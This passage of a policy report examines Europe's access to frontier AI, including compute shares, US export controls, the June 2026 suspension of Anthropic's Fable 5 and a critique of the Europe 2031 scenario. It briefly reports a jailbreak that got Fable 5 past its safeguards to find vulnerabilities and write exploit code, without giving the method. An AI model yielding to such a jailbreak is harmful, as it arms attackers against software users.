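# Europe's Options for Securing Access to Frontier AI

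## What access to frontier AI depends on, and what Europe has

Frontier models are the few most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. As of December 2026, the leading developers are the American companies Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Meta and SpaceX (through xAI, which it bought) also build large models in the United States, as do Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. Europe has one established developer of large general models, Mistral of Paris, whose models trail the best American ones. A European hospital, ministry or carmaker that wants the most capable AI therefore buys the service from an American company, and can use it only as long as that company and the American government allow.

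In April 2026 the AI Office, the branch of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, convened a forum of developers, investors, academics and officials to discuss Europe's position. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises the views of over 100 experts, which are not the Commission's official position. The experts want the EU to strengthen its "sovereign ability to access, select, control, and benefit from frontier AI models", and consider models below the frontier an imperfect substitute. This matters because if a second-rank model worked nearly as well, Europe could solve most of the problem by downloading one.

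### One request, layer by layer

A machine-tool maker in Stuttgart might have maintenance software with an AI assistant. When a technician asks it about a faulty spindle, the software relies on a chain of products and services from several countries to produce an answer. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides that chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, but six layers are enough to show where Europe stands.

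The application is the program on the technician's screen. A German or French software company can write it, and European law governs that company. The EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026), a set of indicators from November, puts business adoption of AI in the EU's 27 member states at 101 per cent of the US level. But American providers receive 83 per cent of the €264 billion that Europeans spend each year on cloud and software services, according to a French estimate that Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) cite in *European Public AI*.

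The application passes the question on to a model. A model consists of weights, a huge set of numbers that determine the output for a given input. Training builds the model by adjusting those weights over weeks or months of computation. Inference is running the finished model to do work, such as answering the technician. Some developers publish their weights. Anyone can then download the open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, and the developer cannot take the copy back. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models to themselves and sell access through an API (application programming interface), a connection over which a customer's software sends requests and receives answers. API access was the most common form of release in 2025, covering 45 of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

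Few of those models come from Europe. Stanford HAI's survey lists 50 of the 2025 models as American, 30 as Chinese and 2 as European, though researchers compile the list by hand and it is not a complete count. By June 2025, developers had trained 33 models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations each, roughly the scale of GPT-4 or larger. Tarkowski and Sieker note that only two were European, both from Mistral.

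American law governs Anthropic, OpenAI and Google wherever their customers are. EU law also applies when they sell in the EU, but it is better suited to setting conditions on sales than to forcing companies to sell. According to a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, any country that relies on foreign companies for AI can face new conditions or restrictions on its access, or lose it entirely, if geopolitics shift.

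Suppose the Stuttgart assistant uses Claude. Anthropic rents most of the machines Claude runs on, mainly from Amazon and Google, while OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the main hyperscalers, the largest of the cloud companies that rent out computing power over the internet. CoreWeave is a "neocloud", a newer kind of company that specialises in renting out AI chips.

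Europe has its own cloud providers, including OVHcloud, Hetzner, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, but they are small. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) puts the three American hyperscalers at 70 per cent of the European cloud market and all European providers together at 15 per cent. SAP and Deutsche Telekom lead the Europeans with 2 per cent each. The European share was 29 per cent in 2017 and fell because local firms only somewhat more than tripled their revenue while the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion in 2024. These figures cover all cloud services, so they are better evidence of who has the customers than of who has the AI chips.

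The cloud service runs in a data centre, which might be in Frankfurt or Virginia. If it is in Frankfurt, German and EU law apply under the territorial principle, which gives a state authority over what happens on its soil. American law may also apply, because the nationality principle gives a state authority over its own companies abroad. Both the US and China have laws that oblige their companies to hand over data to the government wherever the data is stored.

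*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but 48 per cent by investment value, and 56 per cent by value among projects with a stated AI purpose. These are rough estimates because they use investment as a proxy for computing power, the data collection ended in 2024, and more than a third of the total value had no identified operator. If some of those operators are American, the true share is higher. American operation gives the US government a legal claim over a data centre, but actual control depends on whether it can enforce its orders and whether the company cooperates. The claim covers many sites in Europe, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google run over 140 hyperscale data centres, according to Mobile Europe's *European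 cloud providers tread water in growing market*.

Specialised chips in the data centre compute the answer to the technician's question. According to Stanford HAI, the American company Nvidia designed the chips that provide more than 60 per cent of the world's AI compute. Google and Amazon design much of the remainder for their own use, and China's Huawei has a small but growing share. Manufacturing is even more concentrated, with TSMC in Taiwan making almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks three critical parts: silicon wafers from TSMC's most advanced production lines; TSMC's packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon and memory into one unit; and high-bandwidth memory. No European company supplies any of them at scale. Europe's strength is in chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet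 light to print the most advanced chips, and this gives Europe something to bargain with.

Choosing a European model changes the upper layers of this chain but not the lower ones. Mistral has committed to a data centre near Paris with 13,800 chips, all from Nvidia, The Next Web (2026) reported. Eighteen members of the European Parliament objected that the EU's planned "gigafactories", very large publicly supported AI data centres, might deepen the dependence on American chips. A company that loses its API connection loses the model the same day. Losing the supply of new chips takes effect more slowly, because the company still has the ones it bought.

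### How much computing power Europe has

Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. In policy debates, it is usually measured by electrical power. One gigawatt (GW) is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The world's AI data centres had a capacity of 29.6 GW in 2025, which Stanford HAI compares to the peak demand of New York state. Power is a convenient measure for planning a grid, but a less precise guide to how much calculation a site can do, because some chips do far more per watt than others and the chips draw only about half of a data centre's electricity.

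The alternative unit is the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI divides the number of simple operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's number. Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The figures that recur in the European debate, 5 per cent of the world's AI compute for Europe and 80 per cent for the United States, come from *Europe 2031*, a June 2026 scenario about the continent's decline. Its *Compute Forecast* bases the European figure on a database of known and announced AI data centres in Europe of at least 10 MW, which together should reach about 2 GW by the end of 2026. It puts the world total at about 30 GW at the start of that year. Dividing one by the other gives nearly 7 per cent, but the world total grew quickly between those dates. The *Compute Forecast* acknowledges that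 some announced sites may never open, that the database probably misses others, and that ordinary data centres outside it may hold some AI chips. Still, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) had also put Europe at 5 per cent half a year earlier.

"Europe" here means the continent. According to AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026), the Nordic countries currently have the most compute capacity, led by Norway, which is outside the EU.

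The scenario's description of Europe as "controlling" its 5 per cent is too generous, because the database counts data centres by location, regardless of who owns them. One of the largest French projects in it belongs to SoftBank, a Japanese investor. European companies presumably own a smaller share.

Several other counts exist. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate which countries the world's AI chips ended up in. *Pooling Europe's compute*, a study by Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) for the research organisation RAND, estimates the capacity in operation. Researchers at the University of Oxford, whose study ITPro covers in *So much for data sovereignty*, counted the "cloud regions" (clusters of large, linked data centres) that contain AI chips.

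| What is counted | Europe | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of AI data centres, 2026 | about 5% of world | about 80% | about 11% | Europe 2031 |
| Computing power of chips acquired since 2022, by location | not given | 72% of world | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| H100-equivalents in operation, start of 2026 | 123,000 | 1.4 million | not given | Andersson Lipcsey and Negele |
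| AI chip compute, US = 100 | 7 (EU only) | 100 | not given | EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute |
| IT capacity of all data centres, US = 100 | 31 (EU only) | 100 | not given | EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute |
| Cloud regions with AI chips | 27 (EU only) | 26 | 22 | ITPro |

The three counts of AI computing power itself all put Europe at between 6 and 9 per cent of the American level (5 against 80, 123,000 against 1.4 million, and 7 against 100), though the studies probably share some of their data. The RAND study's ratio is more useful than its totals, because it evidently covers only part of the computing power that exists. Stanford HAI gives a world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, eleven times the sum of RAND's figures for Europe and the US.

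The Oxford count makes the EU and the United States look equal because it gives a small cloud region the same weight as a very large one. A comparison by computing power from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, suggests a wide gap: all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe appear to have less combined than a single cluster that Amazon and Anthropic share.

China's share of global AI capacity depends heavily on the unit of measurement. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, because export controls leave Chinese buyers with weaker chips, according to a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's customs data (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Europe 2031 puts China's share at 11.5 per cent in gigawatts and 5 per cent in H100-equivalents, since Chinese chips also use more electricity for the same work. Europe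 buys the same hardware as the United States, so the choice of unit hardly affects the comparison between them.

The distribution of AI compute also looks different when counted by owner. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including any chips they keep abroad, up from 63 per cent early in 2024. A new Microsoft data centre in Sweden would thus raise Europe's share in a count by location but America's share in a count by owner.

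### Three things "sovereign" can mean

People arguing about AI sovereignty often talk past each other, partly because they use the word in different senses. It can mean that a European company or state owns the technology. It can mean legal control, where European governments and courts can give binding orders about the technology that no foreign government can override. Or it can mean dependable use, the ability to keep using the technology without another state's consent.

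The Oxford researchers combine the first two meanings. Their highest level of "compute sovereignty" requires data centres on a country's own territory, run by a domestic company, and only the United States, China and a handful of European countries reach it. Their definition does not cover the chips, which in most of these countries are designed by Nvidia and made in Taiwan. Tarkowski and Sieker are closer to the third meaning. They define sovereignty as resilience, the capacity to keep critical functions going under stress, and consider a fully European supply chain neither realistic nor desirable. They would have European companies run the computers for defence or health care inside the EU, with foreign components where necessary.

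The Stuttgart firm's options show how far the three can diverge. If it uses Claude through an Amazon data centre in Frankfurt, German law applies to the data centre, but American companies own the model and the machines, and the service depends on decisions by Anthropic, Amazon and the US government. If it downloads an open-weight model from Alibaba and runs it on its own server, the technology is no more European, but nobody in China can switch the copy off, though the firm could lose access to the next version. If it uses Mistral, it gets a weaker model, but one with a European owner, under European law, that it can depend on at least until Mistral needs more Nvidia chips.

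Whole countries show the same divergence. Liu and Turobov link Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain through its companies, but to one through production on its territory. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four through production there. Liu and Turobov point out that neither kind of link is enough to give a government control.

The AI Office's experts use four verbs instead of choosing between the meanings. "Access" is closest to dependable use, and "select" adds that Europe should have more than one supplier. "Control" is mostly about law. "Benefit" is about where the profits and productivity gains go, and a customer can get a good part of them without owning anything. None of the four strictly requires a frontier developer in Europe, although the experts also recommend creating the conditions for one.

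## How access can be cut off, rationed or delayed

European customers can lose access to a frontier model, or have to wait for it, in four main ways. The US government can order the developer to stop serving foreigners, as it did with one developer in June 2026. It can also refuse licences for the chips that a data centre needs, or attach conditions to their use. The developer can choose to give other customers access first. And when computing power runs short, a supplier can raise its prices or serve domestic customers before foreign ones. The June 2026 order is documented in detail, but there is much less evidence on shortages.

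### An order to the developer

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released its newest model in two versions, and both were offline by the end of the week. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that could help a cyberattack. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small group of vetted organisations for finding and fixing software flaws.

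The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, or 11:21 pm in Brussels, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, as *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained, it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

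The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, which lets the US Commerce Department tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

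Lutnick gave that second risk as his reason, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report on the letter. He did not explain why the risk had become urgent. Anthropic says officials described their evidence only orally. The evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

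Anthropic and the government disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that many, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but its position has some outside support. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who considered the government's response far out of proportion to the report's contents. Some of the officials involved later regarded the report as misleading, according to New York Times reporting cited in Christakis' *The Anthropic episode* (2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the problem, and that a fix or a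 voluntary pause would have prevented the order.

Accounts of the warning time also differ. An administration official said the government had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 pm phone call that gave the company 90 minutes. Both accounts could be true. Customers had even less time, because Fable 5 stopped working by about 10 pm in Washington (4 am on Saturday in Brussels), less than five hours after the letter arrived.

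Access came back in stages. Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on an attached list and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that a third letter, on 30 June, ended the requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's services the next day, and was due to follow on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Mythos 5 was still available only to the approved American organisations while Anthropic and the government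 discussed access for others.

Anthropic made concessions to get this far. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often, and these then go to Opus 4.8. It promised US agencies expanded early access to future models for testing, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. European customers got back a slightly more restrictive product, and their governments had no part in setting the terms.

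The order's legality is doubtful. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, as long as the customer does not receive the underlying technology or source code. Fable 5's users receive its answers but not its weights. The government could argue that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers, which is called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that argument weak, because the rules do not count giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it had none.

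Members of Congress questioned the legal basis on 18 June in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the order a week later. A European company would be unwise to rely on an American court in such a case, because even an outage of under three weeks does its damage before most lawsuits produce a ruling.

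Running Fable 5 in a Frankfurt data centre would not have preserved access, because the licence requirement covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country as well as exports from the United States, and it applied to Anthropic wherever the machines were. Customers who used the model through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud lost access too. German control over the building would have made a difference only if someone in Europe had held the weights, known how to run them without Anthropic, and been willing to defy American law. Any plan to bring an American developer to Europe, such as Austria's proposal to host Anthropic, has to deal with this problem.

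A second model that already worked did help. The machine-tool maker in Stuttgart could have sent its technicians' questions to Opus 4.8 if its software allowed the switch and somebody knew every place where it called Fable 5. Finding those places is the first recommendation in Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to customers. Some are easy to miss, for example when a product automatically moves to a developer's latest model. In regulated industries, the substitute may also need a new review before use. Opus 4.8 came from the same developer, and a broader order would have stopped it too, which is one reason for companies to contract with several suppliers.

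Contracts offer some protection. Ballesteros and Lundblad (2026), in *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open*, recommend clauses on continued access, switching suppliers and fallback access to essential assets, with real penalties when a service becomes unavailable. They acknowledge that a large customer has less influence when a government acts on security grounds. The penalties look like the weakest part in that case. Lutnick threatened Anthropic with "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and a company facing prosecution at home will stop the service even if its customers could later claim compensation.

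### How the Commission and member states reacted

The European Commission responded within two days. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 14 June that powerful models raised serious cybersecurity concerns everywhere, but that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", Euronews (2026) reported. The next day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). She also urged the EU to speed up measures to reduce its dependence on foreign technology.

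Many of the sharpest reactions were French. Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament, called the order a "kill switch". Jordan Bardella of the far right urged support for Mistral. Gabriel Attal of President Macron's party said that "the AI wars have started", and Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left spoke of a digital colony. In the Netherlands, Geert Wilders joined the calls for AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treats the episode as another step towards normalising such cut-offs.

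Emmanuel Macron raised the matter at the G7 summit, which France was hosting in Evian. On 17 June he and the other leaders discussed with technology executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, how "trusted partners" might use the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Macron called the order a wake-up call about the dangers of AI, but also "in some regards strictly nationalist", the Grenada Chronicle reported. The Commission meanwhile opened talks with the White House after realising that Anthropic could not restore access on its own, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

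Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, does not think this was a kill switch aimed at Europe. The US government reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everybody, including Americans. When Anthropic did not, officials needed a legal tool that worked immediately. No American law clearly allows the government to recall an AI model from the domestic market, but export control was available, and it applies only to foreigners. On this reading, the distinction by nationality came from the statute, and officials were content with the worldwide shutdown that followed. Christakis still considers nationality a poor test for dangerous use, because it shuts out a French defender of critical infrastructure but not an American criminal.

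I find that persuasive for the order of 12 June.

By 26 June the US government was able to write a narrower rule, and the organisations it let back in were American. A French grid operator has the same kinds of flaws to fix but was not on the list. Officials may have started with the infrastructure they are responsible for, rather than acted out of hostility to Europe. Whatever the motive, a European company planning for the next such order should expect to wait longer than its American competitors.

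### Licences for chips and for their remote use

The US government can also restrict exports of AI chips. Its most ambitious attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused. Every other country was in a middle tier and faced a national cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips for 2025 to 2027.

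Ten EU member states were in the top tier: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other 17, including Austria, Greece, Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states, were in the middle tier. A data-centre company could therefore have bought as many chips as it liked for a site in Dresden, but would have competed for a share of a national quota if it built across the border in Poland. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year did not count towards the quota.

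The rule also set conditions on where large cloud companies could build. To get general permission to install chips abroad, a company had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside them. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. The rule covered the weights of the most advanced closed models too, so it could have limited a developer's freedom to place a copy in a middle-tier country.

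Virkkunen and the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, immediately objected that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, which gave them about four months to make their case. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal two days before that date, and the caps never took effect. Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown refers to a policy of not enforcing it.

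Building a data centre inside the EU does not avoid a rule like this, because the licence restricts the data centre itself. But a cap only slows growth, since chips already installed keep working. A customer in a capped country can also rent computing power in an uncapped one, which is fairly easy within the EU's single market. A Polish hospital, for example, can use machines in Germany. Poland would still lose the investment and some of its say over how the machines run.

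Since 19 November 2026, the United States has also required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries instead of importing them. The licence requirement applies to the chips themselves, so the Commerce Department probably has a stronger legal basis than it did in June, when it treated remote access to a model as an export.

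The target is China, so a European company that rents chips for its own work should notice little. But a European data-centre operator with a large Chinese tenant may have to choose between that tenant and its supply of chips, even though the building is in Europe and the contract is under European law. Europeans who use Chinese open-weight models could also be affected. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Europeans would keep the models they have already downloaded but wait longer for new ones.

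### A developer's choice of first users

Europe was waiting for Anthropic's most capable models well before the June order. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to release it publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The Next Web reported that the first recipients were about 40 vetted American companies and some government bodies, and that British financial institutions followed. The UK's AI Security Institute was among the first organisations outside the United States to test the model.

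ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was not on the list. No law obliged Anthropic to include it or to explain the choice. The Commission held four or five meetings with Anthropic and sent officials to San Francisco in late May. Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen to demand access for ENISA. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice.

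Anthropic relented at the end of May and offered ENISA a place in Glasswing, the first for an EU agency, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). They still had to agree on how the agency would keep the model secure, Agence Europe reported. Anthropic also told the EU that it needed the US government's approval, according to DigitalToday. After the order of 12 June, ENISA learned that access was no longer possible.

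The order did not mention the older Mythos Preview. Techzine found that some Glasswing members, including the industrial security company Dragos, continued to use it throughout the ban. So organisations that got access early kept a very capable model, while ENISA had an invitation but no working access.

ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after the first announcement and more than three months after the offer, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA may use the model only for defence and does not have the newer Mythos 5.1. The British institute did not receive version 5.1 either, according to an insider, so early access to one model does not guarantee access to its successor.

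OpenAI, by contrast, gave the EU access to its GPT-5.5-Cyber model in May, and ENISA could test GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release on 3 September. European law was the same for both companies, so the long wait for Mythos must have come from Anthropic's caution, the American restrictions, or both.

On 2 August the EU gained the power to enforce the AI Act's obligations for the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission had said in the spring that it would use its new powers to get access to Mythos if needed, IAPP reported. The Commission has not said whether this threat influenced Anthropic. A regulator's right to examine a model is of limited use to a bank in Milan that wants to use the model to scan its own software. The bank can apply to the developer or look for a rival's model with fewer restrictions.

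The US government now also influences who gets new models first. An executive order of 2 June asks developers to voluntarily submit new models for 30 days of safety testing before general release, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). OpenAI showed the government its GPT-5.6 models before their launch in late June. At the government's request, it released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step.

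The review may not be voluntary in practice. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, and another person described the result as a "de-facto licensing regime". Europe is at a disadvantage if American officials help choose the early partners and mainly know American companies. A review that delays everyone by a month does Europe no particular harm.

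A well-protected data centre in the EU could help a little here. It would not give anyone a place on the list, but it would answer in advance the objection about secure arrangements on the European side, which caused part of the delay over ENISA. The Commission and ENISA are developing a secure testing platform with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, and expect it to be ready by the end of 2026.

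### Shortage and price

Access can also shrink without any decision aimed at Europe. If demand for a model exceeds the computing power available to run it, the developer has to raise the price, limit each customer's use or turn some customers away. Ordinary contracts govern these changes, including how much notice, if any, customers get.

The return of Fable 5 in July is a mild example. Subscribers to several of Anthropic's plans could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, after which they had to buy usage credits to use it. Anthropic did not cite a shortage, and the limits depended on the customer's plan, not on nationality.

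A shortage would be worse for Europe if American law put American customers first. The fictional scenario *Europe 2031* includes such a rationing rule in 2029. The Defense Production Act could already have part of this effect. Christakis considers it a poor tool for shutting a model down, because its main purpose is to make companies accept and prioritise defence-related orders, but that power would be useful in a shortage. A cloud company with full data centres would have to serve the Pentagon first, and might then have no capacity left for a customer in Stuttgart. The Diffusion Rule's requirement that American companies keep half of their AI computing power at home shows that officials have also considered other ways to protect domestic supply.

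A data centre inside the EU would help most here, but its location is not enough. Machines in Frankfurt can serve users in Ohio as easily as users in Stuttgart, and their owner will normally favour whoever pays more, so European customers need to reserve capacity. They have some bargaining power because suppliers want to keep them, and Ballesteros and Lundblad think that heavy use gives a buyer leverage mainly in such commercial dealings. A company that has paid in advance for a fixed amount of capacity in Frankfurt can ask a German court to enforce the contract if the supplier gives the machines to a higher bidder. The contract would offer much less protection against an order from the US government.

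## The Europe 2031 scenario, step by step

Europe 2031 is a story of about 18,000 words in which Europe loses control of its future by 2031, largely because it depends on American AI. It appeared on 11 June 2026, the day before the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users.

Seven people signed the first edition: Daan Juijn, Alex Petropoulos, Stan van Baarsen, Judith Dada, Lily Stelling, Philip Fox and Michiel Bakker. Juijn and Petropoulos work at the Arq Foundation, a Brussels think tank that wants to prepare Europe for transformative AI. The writer Tom Chivers turned the group's outline into prose. A Dutch edition of 28 August adds Maximilian Negele as an author. Negele and Juijn also led the 2025 study that put Europe's share of the world's AI compute at 5 per cent, so the study does not independently confirm the scenario's figure.

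According to Europe 2031's *About* (2026), the contributors did most of the work in their free time. The Arq Foundation paid for things like the website and translation, and no money came from the AI industry. Some authors work in or near that industry. Bakker is a researcher at Google DeepMind and a professor at MIT, and Dada is a partner in a venture capital fund. They all took part in a personal capacity.

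Europe 2031 takes its form from *AI 2027*, an American scenario with two endings, one in which a superintelligent AI kills humanity and one in which humanity survives. The two main characters in Europe 2031 are invented. Caroline Dubois is a French official in the Commission's trade department, and Christian Vogt is a German founder in San Francisco who texts her about what Europe is missing. Everything else up to June 2026 is meant to be fact. The fiction starts in August 2026 and uses made-up companies. Atlas leads in the United States, Helios in Europe and Zimo in China.

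Europe 2031 describes its storyline as "not meant to be a prediction". Its authors do want readers to find this kind of future plausible, and say they tried to make it internally consistent and traceable to present trends. Dada calls it an exercise in "disciplined imagination". A wrong date therefore matters little compared with an event that does not follow from the one before it.

### 2025 and 2026: the misjudgements

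In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Many people in Brussels concluded that Europe could catch up without giant data centres. Europe 2031 argues that this was a mistake, because efficiency and computing power reinforce each other. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and so finds more ways to improve efficiency. DeepSeek's own chief executive named the American ban on chip exports as the company's biggest problem.

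"Europe 2031" argues that Europe misjudged how fast AI would move, how much it would change, and its own ability to catch up. Several circumstances in 2025 made these mistakes harder to notice. At a summit in Paris, the EU announced a €200 billion AI fund, which was mostly repackaged money and hoped-for private investment. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August and encouraged talk of a bubble, just as AI agents were starting to take over programming in Silicon Valley. Most European civil servants could not use the leading models at work because of data-protection rules.

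Not everybody in Brussels agrees with this description. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe accepts that Brussels and Silicon Valley communicate poorly, but says Commission officials "have a strong understanding of the technology". *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026) collects his reaction and several others.

These misjudgements explain Europe's later weakness only if leaders who understood AI better would have acted differently, and the story gives some reason to doubt that. In its fictional August 2026, the German chancellor returns from San Francisco convinced that AI will transform the economy, and the French president and the head of the Commission agree. Their technical advisers want to free data-centre builders from almost all regulation. Their political advisers warn that governments might not survive the public's reaction, and the leaders follow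 the political advice. By this point the obstacle is electoral, so a better understanding of AI among leaders would not remove it.

The leaders instead choose a popular programme of European self-sufficiency. They give €2 billion to a non-profit research organisation, the Frontier AI Initiative, and announce four more gigafactories. The Commission proposes a regulation that would require critical public-sector work to run entirely on European clouds and AI by 2032. Caroline writes a memo asking for a fallback plan in case Helios cannot catch up. Her director calls it thoughtful, but it leads to no action.

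The Commission's real proposal of June 2026, the Cloud and AI Development Act, is milder than the scenario's version. It would create four levels of sovereignty based on how sensitive a public-sector use is, and would leave room for American providers, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. The scenario's next step depends on the stricter version.

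### 2027: ransomware and the end of open models

In the scenario, Zimo publishes an open-weight model in June 2027 that is as good at hacking as Claude Mythos. Criminals use it to break into old and badly protected software, lock the data and demand payment. European hospitals, universities and regional governments suffer most. Many had switched to European suppliers years before the deadline, and Helios is far behind Atlas in cyber defence. Organisations that kept an American contract do better, but they still get the best defensive models two to six months after American customers.

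That delay is realistic, since the EU's cybersecurity agency waited five months for a Mythos model in 2026. The date of Zimo's model is also defensible, because Anthropic expected open models to have similar offensive abilities within six to twelve months of its April announcement.

The weaker assumption is that the quality of the defender's AI model decides who gets hacked. A hospital with up-to-date software and working backups is in a better position whichever model it uses. It could also download Zimo's model and search its own systems for security holes, just as the attackers do. Europe 2031 comes closest to addressing this in a chapter set two years later, which rules out Chinese models for any company with a compliance department. That may be true of a bank in normal times, but a hospital that cannot open its patient records might use one anyway.

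The United States and China then both restrict the release of advanced open-weight models. Washington cites national security, and Beijing cites social stability. Caroline's colleagues are relieved, although attackers keep the copies they already have and the ban can only stop them from getting better ones while the defenders improve.

Much of the later plot depends on these bans. Without them, European companies could respond to American rationing in 2029 by running a recent open model on whatever chips they had. Both governments have to act at about the same time, because if even one country kept publishing strong models, Europe would still have an alternative.

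### 2028: the Dutch give in over ASML

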